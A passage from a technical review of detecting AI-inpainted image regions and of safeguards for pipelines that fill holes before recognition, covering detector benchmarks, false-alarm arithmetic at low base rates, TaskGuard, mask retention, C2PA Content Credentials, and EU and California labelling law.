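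Their comparison also casts doubt on CAT-Net's excellent result on pasted pictures. They tested CAT-Net on TGIF, the forerunner of TGIF2, and got an F1 of 0.23. TruFor scored 0.80 on the same pictures, close to what Mareen and colleagues found. CAT-Net depends on JPEG traces, so its results may differ because the two teams saved or processed the files differently. An investigator who doesn't know a file's history should be careful about relying on CAT-Net.

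DinoLizer's score stayed steady when the researchers lowered the JPEG quality to 40, even when they compressed the pictures twice. Added noise reduced the score considerably. When they shrank the pictures to half size, DinoLizer scored slightly lower than another localiser.

### DiffusionPrint

Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026), in *DiffusionPrint*, kept the existing localisers and replaced the noise signal that they use. Their network learns which differences between patches to ignore and which to pick up:

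1. Take a real photograph, inpaint part of it, and cut out patches of 64 × 64 pixels from outside the hole. Pair each original patch with its regenerated versions. Both show real content, so the network learns to ignore the autoencoder's trace.
2. Take a wholly generated picture and inpaint part of it with the same model. Pair each patch inside the hole with the one it replaced. Both came from the same diffusion model, so the network learns what they have in common.
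3. Train the network to give paired patches similar embeddings, and to separate real patches from generated ones. For each patch, use the 512 most similar patches of the opposite kind from a large store.
4. Freeze the network and pass its output to a localiser such as TruFor, in place of Noiseprint++.

For a patch with embedding $u$, a partner $u^{+}$ and opposites $n_j$, the main training loss is

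$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{u\cdot u^{+}/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot u^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{512}e^{u\cdot n_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.07$$

Suppose there were only one opposite, and the patch had a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.7 with the opposite. The loss would be 0.21, and swapping the two similarities would raise it to 1.64. Dividing the similarities by 0.07 magnifies small differences, which pushes the network to separate patches that look almost alike.

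The researchers trained TruFor on regenerated pictures with object-shaped holes, once with each noise signal. The new signal raised its F1 on object edits by the FLUX.1 dev model from 0.69 to 0.83. For rectangular holes in random places, which TruFor had not trained on, F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.74. The gain was much smaller for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where F1 for random holes rose from 0.23 to 0.25.

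A version of DiffusionPrint trained without FLUX pictures still scored 0.81 and 0.68 on FLUX.1 dev, which suggests that the signal carries over to new generators. But TruFor had trained on FLUX pictures, so the result doesn't show how the whole system would perform on a generator new to it.

### End4 and InpDiffusion

*End4* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to detect inpainting. It adds noise to the picture and, like DIFFender, estimates the clean picture in a single step. A classifier then compares this estimate with the original at several scales. The denoiser is trained only on inpainted pictures, so it should reconstruct them more faithfully than photographs. Training it on both lowered accuracy from 90% to 72%.

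End4 classifies the whole picture and doesn't mark the filled-in region. In the main test, all the fillings came from Stable Diffusion 1.5. End4 was right 90.0% of the time on holes shaped like those in its training data, and 87% to 88% of the time on four other kinds. Four of the five rival detectors stayed near 50%, even after being retrained on the same data.

End4's accuracy was suspiciously similar on two test sets with different hole sizes. It was 87.8% on a set with squares 128 pixels wide and 87.5% on a set with sizes from 16 to 256 pixels. If End4 mainly used the filling, tiny holes should have been much harder, because a 16-pixel square covers only 0.1% of these pictures and End4 shrinks the pictures to half their width before analysis. It may instead be detecting the trace that the autoencoder leaves in the background. A test on pictures with the filling pasted into the original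 background would help to settle this.

*InpDiffusion* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from End4's) uses diffusion to map the altered region. It starts with a mask of random noise and cleans it up over ten steps, guided by features of the picture. At each step, it also predicts the region's outline, which keeps the random sampling from losing fine edges.

InpDiffusion's pixel-level AUC was between 93.7% and 96.2% for fillings from three older kinds of inpainter, but only 84.3% for fillings from diffusion models. On the diffusion fillings, the best rival scored 78.1%, and InpDiffusion without the outline scored 82.4%. Added noise and distortion barely affected InpDiffusion's performance. AUC measures how well the program ranks pixels, so a high value doesn't guarantee an accurate map at a fixed threshold. It also can't be compared directly with DinoLizer's F1.

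### Small holes, new generators and processed files

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini et al., December 2025) tested how well detectors trained on wholly generated images detect inpainting. The best detector, based on the vision network DINOv3, had an AUC of 0.86 on BR-Gen, a collection of images with large filled-in regions. Its AUC was 0.69 on TGIF and 0.52 on the FLUX images in TGIF2, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

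All the detectors were near chance when the hole covered less than 5% of the picture. The DINOv3 detector matched its performance on wholly generated images only when the hole covered about 65%. These detectors first shrink each picture to a fixed size, which could remove some of the evidence in a small region.

Pandolfini and colleagues also rank the generators by difficulty, but this ranking is unreliable because the generators filled holes of very different sizes. The DINOv3 detector scored 0.88 on fillings by LaMa, an older inpainter, and 0.41 to 0.45 on those by FLUX.1. The LaMa holes covered 56% of the picture on average, and the FLUX holes only 5.5%. Testing both generators on the same holes would show how much of the gap comes from FLUX.

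Retraining experiments give better evidence on how localisers handle new generators. When Mareen and colleagues trained MMFusion on regenerated pictures from all the available models, its F1 on such pictures rose from 0.13 to 0.74. Another version, trained only on FLUX pictures with object-shaped holes, scored 0.78 to 0.89 on new pictures of that kind, but only 0.20 on object edits by SDXL and 0.10 on those by Stable Diffusion 2. So a localiser can learn to find filled-in regions in regenerated pictures, but may need new training examples whenever a new generator appears.

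Localisers trained only on objects also became biased towards marking objects. In one picture, Stable Diffusion 2 had regenerated a random box in the background, visibly changing a sign, but TruFor marked a tennis racket that nobody had edited. Adding random boxes to the training reduced this bias.

*GIFTBench*, by Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of changes. Its 115,013 altered pictures include copied and pasted regions as well as AI edits, so its results aren't specific to inpainting. When a localiser was tested on an unfamiliar kind of edit, it mostly missed the altered region and raised few false alarms. A blank map from a localiser is therefore weak evidence that a picture is authentic.

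Training on this broader mix helped overall, but not on every test set. Switching from an older training collection to GIFTBench raised the localiser SparseViT's F1 on BR-Gen from 0.10 to 0.64, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.63 on CASIA, a set of traditional forgeries.

Ordinary compression weakens detection only slightly. Lowering the JPEG quality to 60 reduced the DINOv3 detector's overall AUC from 0.68 to 0.66, probably because its training included repeated compression. AI upscaling is much more harmful, so someone who only wants a sharper picture could erase the evidence by accident. Mareen and colleagues enlarged pasted pictures fourfold with Real-ESRGAN, a popular upscaler, then shrank them back. CAT-Net's F1 dropped from 0.87 to 0.07 and TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. With ordinary resizing, CAT-Net scored 0.73.

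### When almost every picture is genuine

Most of these tests use roughly equal numbers of genuine and altered pictures, or only altered ones. A newspaper or an insurer might receive one altered picture in every 1,000. If its detector caught 90% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, it would flag about 55 genuine pictures for every altered one it caught.

Out of 100,000 pictures, 100 are altered and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine ones. The chance that a flagged picture is really altered is

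$$\frac{90}{90+4995}\approx 1.8\%$$

The alarm still raises the chance that the picture was altered, which was 0.1% before. But if the insurer rejected every flagged claim, it would turn away about 55 honest customers for each altered picture it stopped. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of genuine pictures.

The same detector is far more useful on pictures that already look suspicious. If one in ten of those pictures is altered, two-thirds of the detector's alarms are correct.

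Published precision figures can overstate how reliable a detector's alarms would be when altered pictures are rare. On exchanged pictures, 95.9% of Corvi2023's alarms were correct, but half of that test set was altered. Its scores imply that it caught 11% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the real ones. At those rates, if one picture in 1,000 were altered, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

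A second detector helps if the two make different mistakes. If both have the rates in the insurer's example and their errors are independent, a picture that both flag has about a 24% chance of being altered. Detectors that rely on the same autoencoder trace will tend to flag the same genuine pictures, so the second flag would add much less evidence.

### What a correct alarm leaves open

A detector can be right that a model generated some pixels even when the picture shows the scene accurately. Nebioglu and colleagues passed photographs through an autoencoder, which left their content unchanged, and the detector Corvi2023 flagged 91% of them. If a service purifies every upload, a detector could flag all of them for the same reason.

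Localisation identifies a region to examine, but the filling there might be a repaired scratch, a guess at a covered face or an invented tumour. All three could leave the same forensic traces, so telling them apart requires the original scene or another picture of it. Showing that someone meant to deceive takes evidence about who made the edit and how they used it.

Detecting a filled-in region tells an analyst least when the system fills gaps routinely. If cloud-removal software processes every satellite image, a perfect detector will mark every patch where there was a cloud, including the harmless ones. If an attacker manipulated one of those fills to hide a ship, the analyst would already expect a generated region there.

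## Safeguards in systems that complete images before reading them

A system that fills the hole itself has a mask showing which pixels were generated, whereas a forensic detector has to work that out. The system also has the original picture and can fill the hole repeatedly. Its designers can use all of this in safeguards that run before anyone acts on the recogniser's answer.

### Averaging over many fillings

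Instead of classifying one completed picture, a system can draw many fillings and average the answers:

$$p(y\mid C)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[f(y\mid\hat{x})\big]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}f(y\mid\hat{x}_i)$$

Here $C$ is again the context together with the mask, and $K$ is the number of fillings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used this average to find which parts of a picture a classifier relies on. A region matters if the classifier's answer changes a lot when an inpainter replaces it. Earlier methods greyed out or blurred the region, which gave the classifier pictures unlike its training data. On 1,971 ImageNet pictures, explanations based on a strong inpainter extended least outside the object. Chang and colleagues didn't test the average as a safeguard.

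Take the rider behind the van, with 70/30 odds of a bicycle or a moped. Suppose 20 fillings show 14 bicycles and 6 mopeds, and the classifier gives "bicycle" 98% on each bicycle and 2% on each moped. The average is

$$\frac{14\times0.98+6\times0.02}{20}\approx0.69$$

which is below the 90% threshold, so a person checks the picture. The system has to average the answers and not the pictures, because averaging the pictures would produce a blur.

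A handful of fillings isn't enough. Four fillings would all show bicycles 24% of the time, giving an average of 98%. With 20 fillings, at least 19 must show bicycles to pass the threshold, which happens less than 1% of the time. Even 20 fillings can miss rarer possibilities, and something with a 5% chance of being behind the van would be missing from all of them 36% of the time. Each filling takes 50 to 250 network evaluations, so 20 take 1,000 to 5,000.

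Averaging the recognizer's answers over 20 fillings is reliable only to the extent that the inpainter produces each kind of filling about as often as it occurs in real pictures. An inpainter that paints a hand under every cup will lead to a nearly unanimous wrong answer even without an attacker, and one that takes no random input will paint the same filling all 20 times.

Tampering with the context defeats the method more thoroughly, because every filling starts from the same altered pixels. If a perturbation makes the model paint a moped 99% of the time, all 20 fillings will show mopeds about 82% of the time. Drawing more fillings only gives a more precise estimate of the distribution produced by the altered pixels. DeContext already searches for perturbations that work across many noise draws. A backdoor with a fixed target would also produce 20 matching fillings.

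Compressing or blurring the context differently before each filling might help, since ordinary processing weakened markpainting and VETO. If the answers then changed, the operator would have a reason to look closer. An attacker who expected this could include the same processing in the search, so the safeguard would need testing against an adaptive attack.

### Deciding whether to use the restoration

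A system can also compare the picture before and after processing and keep whichever version is likely to serve the recogniser better. *TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) does this for object detection in noisy, blurred or rainy photographs. In one rainy photograph, the detector correctly identified a cow. After software removed the rain, the picture looked cleaner, but the detector labelled the cow a horse, with higher confidence than it had given the correct label. TaskGuard kept the rainy version.

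It leaves the restoration program and the detector unchanged and works as follows:

1. Restore the damaged picture $x_d$, and subtract $x_d$ from the result to get the change $R$.
2. Run the detector on the restored picture and treat every detection with at least 25% confidence as a correct label. Call these labels $\tilde{Y}$.
3. Compute the gradient of the detector's loss on the damaged picture, using those labels.
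4. Divide the picture into 64 regions and score each one with

$$s_r=-\nabla_{x_d}L(x_d,\tilde{Y})\cdot(W_r\odot R)$$

   where $W_r$ selects region $r$. A positive score means that the change in that region should lower the loss.
5. Summarise the scores, the detections in both pictures and the size of the change in 43 numbers. A simple regression turns these into a predicted benefit, and the system uses the restored picture only if the prediction exceeds about 0.108.

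The regression learned from 350 photographs with added noise, for which the true benefit was known. Pham then tested it on 200 other photographs, each with four kinds of damage at three strengths. In the table, a restoration counts as harmful if it raised the detector's loss, and precision is mean average precision.

| Damage | Harmful, always restoring | Harmful, TaskGuard | Precision, always restoring | Precision, TaskGuard |
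|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 19.5% | 11.0% | 0.517 | 0.510 |
| Motion blur | 7.8% | 4.8% | 0.506 | 0.501 |
| Rain | 32.5% | 7.7% | 0.546 | 0.535 |
| Defocus | 24.7% | 12.8% | 0.486 | 0.483 |

TaskGuard avoids many of the harmful restorations but slightly lowers average precision. On the three kinds of damage that weren't in its training, it rejected 32.7% of restorations, while the harmful share fell by only about 13 points. Most of the rejected restorations would therefore have done no harm, though their benefit must have been small, because TaskGuard kept 93.3% of the total benefit.

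A higher loss doesn't always change what the detector reports. Only about a third of the harmful restorations lowered the detector's accuracy on the picture or made it miss more objects, compared with 14% of the others. By this more practical measure, TaskGuard reduced the share of pictures that got worse from 18.3% to 11.6% on the three unfamiliar kinds of damage.

TaskGuard restored only eight of 198 photographs of real rain. Precision was 0.358 with no restoration, 0.377 with those eight restored and 0.382 with all of them restored. Most of the benefit seems to have come from these few pictures, which is a good argument for not restoring everything.

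The weak point is step 2. If restoration has turned a cow into a convincing horse, the temporary label is "horse", and the gradient measures whether the change helps the detector find a horse. Pham acknowledges that confident mistakes can corrupt the signal. An attacker who steered a completion would also control those labels, and the tests did not include an attacker.

They didn't involve holes either. Rain and blur leave traces of the object, so the damaged picture is a reasonable fallback. For a hole, the fallback is a blank area or whatever covers the object, and the regression would probably need new training. In the noisy photographs used for development, 48.3% of the changed regions made detection worse, and every picture contained both helpful and harmful changes, so a system with several holes to fill might do better to judge each one separately.

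In *TaskIR*, Tu, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead train the restoration program itself with feedback from recognition tasks. During training, an undamaged reference picture keeps that feedback tied to the real scene. The program has no reference picture once it is in use, so a result that is easier to recognise can still be false.

### Keeping the mask and the original

The simplest safeguard is to store the original picture and the mask with the completed picture, and to pass all three to the next program. If a user masked something visible in the original, the recogniser can read the original instead.

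Otherwise, the system can read the visible pixels separately, using a recogniser $f_v$ trained on pictures with blank regions. It then accepts an answer only if both readings support it:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}f(y\mid\hat{x}_i)\ge t\quad\text{and}\quad f_v(y\mid C)\ge t_v$$

Suppose $t$ is 0.9 and $t_v$ is 0.8. If a lamp post hides a strip of a parked car, $f_v$ might give "car" 93% and every filling might show a car, so the system accepts the answer. For the rider, $f_v$ gives "bicycle" 70%, so the system abstains and sends the picture to a person.

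The second condition also catches some tampering that averaging misses. If a perturbation makes all 20 fillings show mopeds while $f_v$ still gives "moped" 30%, the readings disagree and the system abstains. The check fails if the perturbation also fools $f_v$, which an attacker who knew about it would try to do.

A system that abstains on the exact type of vehicle can still give a broader answer. All 20 fillings show a two-wheeler, and the helmet and shoulders above the van may be enough for $f_v$ to give the same result. The system can then report a two-wheeler and leave the type open. If the purpose is to count cars, nobody needs to review the picture.

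Researchers have tested parts of this design. DIFFender did nearly as well against one patch attack when it left the hole blank, so the visible pixels alone were often enough. PatchCleanser's guarantee comes from comparing the answers a recogniser gives when different parts of the picture are hidden. But an ordinary recogniser may handle missing pixels badly, as the tests of Themis showed, so $f_v$ needs its own training. The thresholds need tuning on real cases, because a system that abstains too often moves the work to people, who may start approving pictures without looking properly.

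The method depends on having the right mask. An editor that works from an instruction alone generates every pixel, so strictly speaking its mask covers the whole picture and no original pixels remain to read. The operator can still compare the output with the stored original. When someone submits a picture that is already complete, there may be no mask and no original, and the operator has to rely on forensic localisers, which often miss small or regenerated regions.

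### Signed records of origin and edits

A signed record can carry information about a picture from one organisation to another. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and its public name is Content Credentials. When a camera that supports it takes a photograph:

1. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the image data, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel value.
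2. It writes a set of statements, which can include the camera model, the place and a thumbnail, and adds the hash.
3. It lists these statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It stores the whole record in the image file.

To check the file, a program verifies the signature, looks up the signer's certificate and recomputes the hash. Any markpainting perturbation added after signing, however faint, would change the hash. As long as the record is intact, this check gives a definite answer about whether someone changed the picture, whereas forensic detectors can only give an estimate.

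Editing software can add a new provenance record that refers to the camera's original one. The new hash covers the edited pixels, which no longer match the camera's hash, so anyone checking the file must trust the editing program's record of the changes. A completion program that records its edits accurately could include the mask, and the next recogniser could then treat the generated pixels differently.

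In a white paper, C2PA (2025) says that Content Credentials show only whether the signed record is well formed and free from tampering, not whether its statements are true. A signing camera pointed at a screen would produce a valid record of a false scene. C2PA also acknowledges that someone may edit a picture without updating its history, and that a later signer can add a new record despite the gap. Someone could use a program that writes no record to fill a hole in a picture, then export the result from a program that does. The new signature could be valid even though the filling would be missing from the history.

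Records also get lost by accident. Resizing or converting a picture can remove or invalidate them, according to Fastly's *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum*. Fastly's image service removes embedded metadata by default to make files smaller, but customers can now choose to keep and re-sign the credentials.

C2PA allows software to recover a lost record by using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find a copy in a database. A fingerprint can match near duplicates, so a photograph with a small filled-in region might lead to the record of the untouched original. That would be useful to an investigator, who could compare the two. But software that displayed the recovered record without comparing them could make the altered picture look authentic.

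The checking software can also fail. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports that an update for the web publishing system Drupal fixed several such faults but left important limitations.

### How widely people use them

C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates use Content Credentials in live applications. According to C2PA (2026), TikTok has labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, using credentials together with watermarks, creator education and labelling tools. Neither figure measures the share of photographs that reach a recogniser with a valid Content Credentials record.

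Gaps remain even in professional news photography. PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) reports that C2PA support was still in development in February for Photo Mechanic, a program press photographers have used for decades. Its maker said that most cameras that sign pictures lacked trusted timestamps. Without one, a checker may be unable to tell whether a picture was signed before the camera's certificate expired. The news agency AFP plans to finish a working demonstration of signed video in early 2027, according to TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity*.

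For now, an insurer that rejected every unsigned photograph would probably turn away most honest customers. Signatures are much more useful where one organisation controls the cameras and can reject anything unsigned. A hospital could do this by using the signing feature of its CT scanners.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form software can read. The duty began on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The voluntary code calls for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for news photographs, says only C2PA meets the criteria for the metadata. Companies that break the underlying law can be fined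 up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 exempt from marking the filling in of pixels to change a picture's proportions or make it clearer, the completion of its edges, and technical reconstruction inside medical devices. Adding, removing or replacing an object does require a mark if it changes the picture's meaning.

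The guidelines also exclude output that passes only between machines and is never shown to people. A pipeline that fills a hole and sends the picture straight to a classifier could therefore fall outside the marking duty, even if the classifier's answer affects someone. The exclusion makes sense for a rule meant to help people recognise synthetic content, but it leaves the operator responsible for keeping the mask. Providers don't have to record a full history of edits, so a compliant mark may show that a model altered the picture but not where.

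California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026. Later provisions from the California Legislature require large platforms to detect standard provenance data from 2027 and impose duties on camera and phone makers from 2028. Platforms must not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 853*. TechInformed reports that a bill pending in August would rewrite other parts of the act.

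These rules should make marks more common on pictures from companies that comply. An attacker who runs an open model can leave the mark out, so an unmarked picture may still contain generated pixels.

### Matching safeguards to the problem

The table compares the safeguards for each source of error. Many entries are inferences from how the methods work, because few studies have tested them against an attacker.

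| Source of error | Averaging over fillings | Choosing whether to restore | Keeping the mask and abstaining | Signed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The context is ambiguous and nobody interferes | Reveals the doubt if the model's proportions are realistic | May avoid a harmful change, but untested on holes | Strong, if the visible pixels get a separate reading | Can show that a program filled the hole |
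| Someone alters the visible pixels | Weak, because all the fillings can agree on a falsehood | Untested | Helps unless the changes also fool the separate reading | Exposes changes made after signing |
| Someone steers the sampling | Helps if the operator draws new fillings with an untampered program | Untested | Helps if the operator has the true mask and original | Depends on an honest signer |
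| The model has a backdoor | Weak, because the trigger affects every filling | Untested | Helps if the trigger doesn't fool the separate reading | Little help, because the record describes the picture and not the model's weights |
| Someone chooses a misleading mask or prompt | Weak | Untested | Strong, if the original shows what the mask covered | May lead back to the original |
| Someone submits a completed picture as a photograph | Requires finding the filled region first | Requires the original | Requires the mask or the original | Strong only where the operator can refuse unsigned pictures |
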